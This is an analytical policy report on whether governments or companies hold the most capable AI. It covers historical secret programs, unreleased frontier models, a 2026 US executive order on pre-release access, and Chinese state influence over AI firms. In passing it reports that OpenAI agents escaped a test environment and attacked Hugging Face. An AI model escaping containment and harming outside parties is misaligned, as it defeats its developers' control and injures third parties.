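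Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for about 16 years. If a tenth of its 30,000 staff knew enough to expose it, there was one decisive defection in 48,000 person-years. That rate is much lower than the invented figures of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year used in the leak calculation for a secret AI program. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case and an assumed share of informed staff. The Soviet Union also controlled the press and let few people travel abroad, so a program in a democracy would probably leak sooner.

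Biopreparat is better evidence that a government could hide an AI program than that a secret program would lead commercial ones. Its scientists became very good at turning diseases into weapons, work the United States had given up in 1969. But the Soviet Union was behind Western universities and companies in biotechnology generally, and its leaders had set up Biopreparat partly to catch up. The civilian disguise worked because vaccine factories and weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment. A commercial data centre could hide secret AI work in the same way.

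### How governments lost their lead in integrated circuits

Governments bought almost all the early integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor. The US armed forces were the first big users, but they did not invent the technology. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a paper from the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, describes how the Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for research into smaller electronics. The Army alone spent $26 million on one approach. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments then built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 with no government money, and his design fitted none of the military programs.

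Private buyers were sceptical at first. IBM, the largest private customer of the big semiconductor firms, decided against integrated circuits for its new line of computers. Two government orders moved them into large-scale production, one for the guidance computer of the Apollo spacecraft and the other for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Within six years, other customers were buying more than the government:

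| Year | US shipments of integrated circuits | Bought by the federal government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The government's purchases grew almost 29-fold over this period, but the whole market grew 78-fold, so the government's share fell. Military and aerospace customers' share of all US semiconductor sales also fell, from 50% in 1960 to 10% in 1979. An estimate for the mid-1980s put the military's share at 7%.

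As other markets grew, chipmakers lost interest in military orders. The armed forces wanted chips that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, and that would stay in production for as long as a weapon was in use. By the late 1970s, military equipment was falling behind the state of the art. The Pentagon began a program to catch up in 1979. Its cost rose from about $200 million initially to almost $1 billion by 1988.

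The program cost a billion dollars and produced the faster chips it had aimed for, but it didn't restore the military's lead. Few weapons received the chips, and Slomovic found only one aircraft, the F-111D, that was being fitted with them. Meanwhile Intel, which had stayed out of the program partly for fear of security restrictions, was about to introduce a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

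Companies had feared such restrictions for decades. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947 without military funding, worried that the armed forces would classify it. It told them about the device only a week before presenting it to the public.

Defence now accounts for a much smaller share of demand for semiconductors, computer hardware and software than it once did, according to *Federal Policy and Semiconductors, Hardware, and Software*. Commercial AI has relied even less on military customers than integrated circuits did, because frontier models had large civilian markets before the Pentagon started buying them in quantity.

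### Civilian cryptography after 1976

Governments tried harder to keep their lead in cryptography. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted a chip that would have given officials access to its encryption keys. Before the 1997 British election, GCHQ pressed for a ban on public-key encryption unless the government held everyone's private keys, according to Pessimists Archive.

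These efforts slowed the spread of strong encryption but did not stop it. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and researchers in many countries could publish new methods. The US government relaxed most of its encryption export rules in 2000. In 2001 it replaced DES with a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers who had won an open international contest. The NSA approved this cipher for Top Secret information in 2003.

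Agencies may still know ways to break codes that academics do not. In 2012 researchers examined Flame, a spying program that press reports attributed to the United States and Israel. They found that it used a previously unknown variant of an attack on MD5, a method that computers had used to check whether software was genuine. Academics had already published similar attacks, so Flame's developers were ahead of them in one technique, but probably not by much.

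### Conditions that favour a government lead

Five conditions recur in the cases where governments led, although no case depended on all five. AI in 2026 does not fully meet any of them.

| Condition | Where it helped a government | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No commercial market | Atomic bombs, stealth aircraft | Not met: OpenAI alone has about a billion users |
| Government as sole buyer | Stealth aircraft, integrated circuits in 1962 | Not met: governments are a small part of the market |
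| Control of the few experts | Los Alamos, GCHQ | Not met: most of them work for companies |
| Power to stop publication | Atomic bombs, differential cryptanalysis | Partly met: companies keep many methods secret, but governments have limited power to silence them |
| Modest cost relative to state budgets | Cryptography, the Manhattan Project | Partly met: the United States could afford a program but not easily outspend the companies |

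The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, which was modest only relative to the wartime budget, at less than 1% of US federal spending from 1942 to 1945. The cryptography work required few resources by any standard, since Cocks worked out his method in a single evening.

A secret lead can last without the other conditions if the research is inexpensive. IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis while working for a commercial customer, yet the lead lasted 16 years because the few people who knew the idea kept quiet. A secret method for training AI therefore resembles this 1970s case more closely than a secret model does. The parallel is imperfect because a cryptographer can check an idea with mathematics, while an AI researcher may need many chips to test a method.

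Israel quickly gained control of experts when it called up reservists for Unit 8200 during the war in 2023, and a larger country could do the same in wartime.

Governments could also gain more power over publication. The US Atomic Energy Act covers secret information about nuclear weapons even if private researchers produced it with their own money, while ordinary classification covers only information the government owns or controls. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats the act as a precedent for letting agencies classify AI research done outside government. Any such scheme would have to survive constitutional challenges.

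The one major court test of the nuclear secrecy rule was inconclusive. In 1979 the US government sued a magazine, The Progressive, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere. AI methods would be at least as hard to keep secret once several companies knew them.

The executive branch has begun to influence what companies release. The Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* says that officials have been reviewing proposed models since June 2026 and were heavy-handed with two of Anthropic's. These reviews give the government some control over public access to a model, but they do not put it ahead of the company that trained the model.

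*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that every dual-use technology that materially changed the power of states came under government authority in national security uses, whether it originated in the public or private sector. If so, AI's commercial origins would do little to protect it from government control.

The argument is about who may use a technology for military purposes, and explicitly not about who owns the underlying science. With integrated circuits, for example, the Pentagon restricted the sale of its special chips, while companies kept making commercial chips that were more advanced. A government can similarly gain authority over military AI without training the best model.

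### Criticism of the Manhattan Project comparison

People compare AI with nuclear weapons more often than with integrated circuits. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the nuclear comparison is misdirecting AI policy. But she accepts that both cases show the danger of giving individuals so much responsibility, since a US president can order a nuclear launch alone and the heads of a few AI companies can make decisions that might eventually harm millions of people.

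Gibbons then sets out where the two differ. Voters choose the president, and Congress can impeach one, while company executives answer to investors and shareholders. Nuclear-armed states also go to great lengths to prevent theft and unauthorised use of their weapons, an effort US officials call "surety". But AI companies, she notes in War on the Rocks, make their money by distributing models quickly and widely. She doubts that they could keep capable models under comparable control, and cites the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face.

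Her point about surety is weaker for a model that a company or agency never releases, because the developer can guard it much as a state guards a weapon. But the escaped agents were in a closed test, so withholding a model does not guarantee control over it.

Other critics say the comparison is historically inaccurate. A column in Mint calls the two polar opposites, because the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly contrasts private AI development with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Telecommunications is a poor example for the United States, where a private company ran most of the telephone system and invented the transistor.

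Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that AI development differs from the Manhattan Project because private profit and borrowed money drive it. He repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This financing makes it harder to imagine frontier work moving quietly into a classified program, because investors and lenders would want to know why a company's most valuable product had disappeared from its plans.

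The fact that governments led in nuclear weapons therefore doesn't mean they will lead in AI. But the Manhattan Project does show that a democracy can hide a huge technical effort from almost everyone for three years, at least in wartime, and that foreign spies may be among the few who know about it.

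## What do companies hold back, and does government see it?

A company usually finishes its strongest model weeks or months before outsiders can use it. Government officials may not know the model exists during that time. In June 2026, the United States set up a voluntary system to let officials see some of these models before release.

### Why the best model is usually unreleased

After a model finishes training, staff spend weeks preparing it for customers, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. They teach it to refuse harmful requests, build infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve its performance on important tasks. During those weeks, the company's employees can typically use the model without restrictions. High running costs matter less then because a few thousand employees send far fewer requests than the public would.

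*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release, partly for safety testing. It also gives a commercial reason for delay. A model that can do the work of engineers and researchers helps its owner build the next model, and selling it would give competitors the same help. Google, for example, had a coding assistant trained on its private data that only its staff could use. The article suggests that companies might never release some important systems.

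Competition discourages companies from delaying releases for long. A developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales and may lose customers to a competitor that releases a slightly weaker one. Companies probably have the strongest incentive to withhold a model that speeds up AI research, because it could be worth more inside the company than on the market.

Companies also restrict some models because of the danger they pose. In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic offered the model only through an early-access program. On 2 June it announced that it was expanding the program from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive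 Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The public later got Fable 5, a version of the newer Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in cyber, biology and AI research. A restriction like this can last indefinitely, unlike the delay while a company prepares a model for customers.

### Estimates of the lead

In August 2025 Acharya and Delaney wrote that AI systems "considerably ahead" of public ones increasingly remained inside companies. Their main example was OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model, which the company did not plan to release for months. They did not measure how far ahead such systems were. The "months" they mention are how long companies wait before releasing models, and one model's results in competition mathematics are weak evidence of its lead in other work.

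The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 unreleased models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier. The figure is plausible, but it is best read as an informed guess, because the Institute presents no calculation for it and does not say which models it compared. The Institute also wants the government to have more access to these models, so a large lead would help its case.

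OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in December 2024 and released it four months later. OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer than that, since training could have ended well before the announcement. But developers can keep training a model after they announce it, so the version they release may differ from the one they announced. The government at least knew that o3 existed, because OpenAI had announced it.

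Fable 5 became publicly available in June, about two months after the Mythos preview in April. That gap agrees with the Institute's estimate, but it is a single case, and Fable 5 was a reduced version of a later model. Even after its release, the public did not have access to cyber capabilities equal to those of Mythos.

OpenAI held back two more models in the autumn of 2026. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The existence of both models is well established, but neither case shows how many months ahead of public models OpenAI was. OpenAI chose which manuscripts to publish and warned that some results could contain errors. A shelved model stays ahead of public models only until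 someone releases an equally good one.

Even without a reliable figure, a calculation shows why some company will usually have a better model than the public has. If a developer finishes an improved model every three months and takes two months to release each one, its staff have a better model than its customers two-thirds of the time. With three such developers on unrelated schedules, the chance that none of them has an unreleased improvement is (1/3)³, or about 4%. If release takes four months, each developer's staff are always at least one model ahead of its customers, and two models ahead a third of the time. These numbers are invented, and a developer's unreleased model may be better than its own public model without being better than a competitor's.

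A delay adds to a company's lead over the public only if it comes after the model is trained. Anthropic's chief executive said in early December 2026 that the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. During the postponement, Anthropic's staff have no new model to use in private, and the public can catch up to the models the staff already have.

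### Executive Order 14409

The US government had some early access to company models before June 2026. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) receive major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Meta had not joined, and in June *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was urging it to.

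President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Mythos had alarmed officials. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, and a later one would have given the government 90 days with each model. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to design the system. They had to consult other offices, including NIST.
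2. These agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
4. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
5. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The framework must include rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
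6. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not authorise mandatory licences or approval for new models, so a developer can ignore the process and release its model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the change from 90 to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he also said the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, not for minor new versions. A model far ahead in mathematics or biology could fall outside it.

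The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, not forward from the end of training. The longer a company uses a model internally, the later the government sees it:

| Time from end of training to release to partners | When the government's access begins, if it gets the full 30 days |
|---|---|
| 1 month | When training ends |
| 2 months | About 1 month after training ends |
| 4 months | About 3 months after training ends |
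| No release planned | The order sets no date |

A developer could offer access sooner, and the first CAISI agreements already allowed for access before release. But under the order alone, a company's staff could have a new model to themselves for most of the time before release.

### The framework since June 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework is not classified, but a White House official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

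White House staff went over the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that companies not invited to the meetings did not know what was in the framework. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September.

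The secrecy makes it hard to say how much the order has changed. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, it would mainly standardise existing practice and give the NSA a larger role. The Next Web is more critical in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), arguing that secret tests and thresholds amount to a barrier companies cannot publicly challenge. Companies can still release models without taking part, though a developer that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse.

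The public has also lost one source of information about unreleased models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while the agencies carried out the order. The government could therefore be learning more about the frontier while outsiders learn less. Because the government's tests are classified, a company could keep its model a trade secret and the public would not see the government's assessment of it either.

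Critics have focused on the NSA's power and the choice of partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. She proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic gives his concern some basis.

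A second voluntary arrangement covers models earlier in their development. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to monitor models during training as well as after deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the auditors examine models in training, outsiders will see some unreleased models. But the companies hire the auditors, who would not necessarily tell the NSA about a new capability they found.

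### The undisclosed-models argument

The America First Policy Institute calls a model "undisclosed" if only the developer's staff know about it and can use it. It argues that such models escape Executive Order 14409 because the order gives the government access before a planned external release. If a company used a model for cyber work or AI research and never planned to release it, the company would never have to disclose it. The Institute also complains that the export controls the government briefly placed on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June did not cover a successor that reportedly finished training later that month.

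The Institute's best example is Safe Superintelligence, the company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. It has never released a model, so the Institute says the government cannot see what it is doing. A system that gives officials access shortly before each release would not cover a company that releases nothing. But there is no public evidence that Safe Superintelligence has a frontier model, and the computing power it would need limits how far ahead a small company could get.

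The order's wording only partly supports the Institute's argument. One clause invites developers to ask whether "model(s) under development" count as covered frontier models. Developers need not be planning a release, so the NSA could designate an internal-only model. The next clause provides for access up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. If no release is planned, there is no date from which to count the 30 days. The government could therefore learn that a company has a very capable internal model without getting any further access to it.

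It is also unclear how much officials would see while deciding whether a model qualifies. They might run the secret tests themselves, which requires access to the model, or rely on the company's results. The Institute acknowledges this uncertainty. The unpublished framework may already settle the question, so outsiders cannot tell whether the loophole still exists in practice.

The Institute offers three remedies:

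- Interpretation: the agencies could read "under development" to mean that they get access as soon as a model equals or beats the best one otherwise available within the company.
- Compulsion: the president could require top companies to submit such models to agencies like the NSA and the Treasury.
- Reporting: companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best internal models. The reports could include test scores, the computing power used for internal work, and security weaknesses. This could be voluntary or mandatory.

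Interpretation fits the order most easily because it would only require changing the framework. But participation would remain voluntary, so a company that wanted to hide a model could decline. Compulsion would prevent this, but it would need a legal basis outside this part of the order, which can't be used to create mandatory licensing or approval. A duty to show officials a model is arguably neither, but it would still go against the order's voluntary approach. Reporting would be less demanding for companies than handing over a model, and the government could learn about models that no one plans to release. But officials would have to trust the companies' descriptions.

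All three remedies also have a practical problem. The Institute wants the classified tests to determine when a company must disclose a model, but a company cannot know its score on a secret test unless the government shares the test or runs it on the model. Agencies would need to place testers or testing software inside the companies. They might have many models to examine, because developers train many versions. In July 2025 a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Most were probably variants or experiments rather than improvements on xAI's best model.

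The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so the remedies would miss some of the models that companies have most reason to keep to themselves. A model unusually good at designing AI experiments could give its owner a large advantage without being much better at cyberattacks. The Institute recommends adding tests for other dangers, such as biological weapons, as models improve. It mentions the use of internal models for AI research but does not propose a test for it.

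### Secrecy without a government program

Trade secrecy alone can keep the most capable AI hidden from the public and from most of the government. People who suspect that some existing AI is better than anything they can buy are probably right much of the time, but this is not evidence that a government has it. Ordinary commercial development can also explain why company employees hint at remarkable unreleased systems, since companies normally have systems they haven't released yet.

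The government's own instructions suggest that companies make the best models. Three days after the executive order, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A tightly held secret program could exist alongside such a policy, but the memorandum shows that the agencies did not yet have wide access to the companies' best models.

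Companies sometimes tell officials what their unreleased models have found. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research on encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found an algorithm that in theory solves some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. Anthropic tested whether this could become a practical attack on widely used systems and concluded that it could not. Before publishing, it shared the results with the US government and outside cryptographers.

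Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether the statement referred to Anthropic's research, and that the NSA spoke of companies in the plural. Some of the discoveries may therefore still have been secret.

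In the 1970s GCHQ was years ahead of civilian researchers on public-key encryption, but in 2026 companies were telling the NSA about cryptographic weaknesses that their models had found. The NSA may have already known about the weaknesses and kept quiet, as it did with differential cryptanalysis, so the disclosures are only weak evidence that the NSA had no comparable model. They are stronger evidence that unreleased company models were producing results important to national security. The agencies received those results because the companies chose to share them, and a company can share a result without giving anyone access to the model that found it.

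## Is the frontier in China commercial or state-run?

As in the United States, companies train China's strongest publicly known AI models. McFaul and Bresnick study Chinese military purchasing at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), they wrote that, to their knowledge, the country's leading commercial developers build its most capable models and the government does not. But the Chinese state has much more power over private companies than the US government does, so a model built by a company can still be largely under state control.

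### The companies and their money

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had set up. Alibaba, the retail and cloud company behind the Qwen models, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, can pay for AI research from their other businesses. Moonshot AI, the startup that develops Kimi, has private investors, including Alibaba.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2019. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, but by mid-July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion. It had also taken money from funds owned by Chinese city governments, so it was never purely private.

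Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes this as a national strategy. Free models spread quickly, and their many users help to improve them. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen.

### Distance from the American frontier

Analysts often measure China's lag by how many months earlier an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025.

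The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found a similar gap in 2026 using a method from educational testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

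CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points on the resulting scale in April, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. DeepSeek's model was roughly level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

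| Test | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly not | 79% | 46% |
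| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

The best models solve almost all the mathematics problems, so those problems no longer distinguish between them. Developers may also have trained on public tasks, deliberately or not. The hacking challenges are public too, yet the gap on them is wide, which suggests that difficulty also matters.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched OpenAI's six-month-old GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of a four-month-old Anthropic model.

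In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building web pages on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI had previously estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months.

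Some percentage comparisons make the gap between American and Chinese models look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, based on a set of tests called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best score was 83.4 (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). By the same scores, DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's did. Near the top of the scale, a small difference in score can also represent many months of work.

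By late November, American models had pulled ahead again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which had recently changed its method. The article estimates that the Chinese lag could reach nine months and cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months.

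Most 2026 estimates that measure China's lag in months put it between four and nine. They compare public models, and American companies may have unreleased models about two months ahead of their public ones. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but outsiders know less about them.

### State power over private companies

China's leaders have long tried to make civilian and military industry help each other. Deng Xiaoping's 1978 policy encouraged arms manufacturers to also make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced a broader strategy called military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. Under this strategy, the armed forces draw on the technology of civilian companies and universities, and private companies compete with state-owned ones for military contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025)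 notes that Beijing now uses the term less often in public but still has the same goals.

Military-civil fusion works mostly through incentives such as contracts and subsidies. The state also has more direct ways to influence an AI company:

- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Other laws let the government mobilise companies and requisition property for defence.
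- Communist Party members form party cells inside private companies, which must make room for their activities. A cell does not usually run the company, but it gives the party information and a way to apply pressure.
- Government funds own shares in some developers. In a few large internet companies, the state holds a stake of about 1% in an important subsidiary, which can come with a seat on the board.
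- Chatbots for the general public must pass a government security assessment.

Officials also give companies guidance that is hard to ignore. McFaul and Bresnick report that Beijing has been pressing AI developers to use fewer foreign chips, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on domestic ones. Foreign chips are generally better, so these companies are accepting a commercial disadvantage to follow state policy.

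The US government can pressure companies too, but US companies can resist in public. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, criticised them openly and won one of its two lawsuits. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and business leaders who challenge the government take a large risk. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, less than two weeks after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The following year, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

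None of this means that the state directs the developers' daily work. They compete hard for customers, and the government wants them to succeed. But it could ask one of them for a secret military variant or early access to an unreleased model, and the company would have little ability to refuse or tell anyone. In the United States, such a request would probably cause a visible dispute before any company complied.

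### What the Chinese army buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes some of its contracts. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, which they believe is the largest such dataset in any public study. They used language models to select the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. The notices named 1,560 winners, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice.

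Of these 338 suppliers, 243 (72%) were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, but most were small. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for state-owned companies. They received 26% of the three groups' total disclosed contract value, while state-owned companies received 63%. Eleven of the 15 suppliers that won the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

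The line between private and state-owned companies is also blurred. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, used to belong to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. iFlytek sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives. Another vendor, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA a combat drone. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute had founded the company, and two provincial-level governments had invested heavily in it.

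The study counts everything from drones to virtual reality as AI, so it is not mainly about language models. The notices with a listed price total $535.5 million over two years, about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. CSET judged in an earlier study that the PLA invested roughly as much in AI as the US military did, so the notices probably cover only a small part of the total. They exclude all classified purchases, and the dataset is missing some notices from early 2023.

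For language models, the PLA relies on the same companies as everyone else in China. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems based on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another request was for software to command groups of drones, and a unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training ground where DeepSeek and similar models could carry out "intelligent attack". *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA sought AI for uses ranging from sensors to command decisions. These requests don't show whether the units received what they asked for.

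Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. These companies build software and hardware around the model, and because its weights are public, they can do so without DeepSeek's help or permission. A military contract that mentions DeepSeek is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek itself works for the army.

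Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Engineers at the National University of Defense Technology praise them for needing little computing power, which suits drones and electronic warfare. Researchers at an artillery academy found the largest model too big for small unmanned vehicles, while a smaller one sometimes chose targets too aggressively. These problems are ordinary when adapting a commercial product, and nothing in the articles suggests that the researchers had a better model.

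The hardware requests are also small. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory publicly requested 16 Nvidia H100s, which China cannot legally buy, to study radar and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 145,000 of these chips.

Like the Pentagon's purchases, these records cover ordinary users, so they are only weak evidence against a small secret program. But they show that the PLA as a whole has not been using a military model that makes DeepSeek unnecessary.

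### The case for a hidden state program

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, thinks it quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he calls it arrogant to assume that Americans must have the best AI. He was speaking of the Chinese in general, so any unreleased models could belong to companies.

China's government has organised large AI projects before. In 2021 a state-backed research institute in Beijing announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion weights and was one of the largest models in the world. Tang Jie, who led the work, was also a founder of Zhipu. State telecommunications companies and local governments own many data centres, where a secret program could look like ordinary cloud computing.

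The state has also kept powerful computers out of public view. China stopped submitting its best supercomputers to the international ranking around 2020, and outsiders learned about one of them, the new Sunway machine, largely from scientific papers. In a 2021 paper, its users reported about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at reduced precision. About 11,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would match that speed, so the Sunway machine would be much too small for a frontier training run.

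In early 2025, the press reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The government might impose restrictions like these because the researchers know state secrets, but it could also do so only because it fears that they might leave for American companies, reveal trade secrets or face arrest abroad.

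### The case against a hidden state program

A shortage of chips is the main obstacle. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, half as many as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. At 4-bit precision, Tom's Hardware reports 35 to 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for Nvidia's new Rubin chip and 2 × 10¹⁵ for Huawei's new chip.

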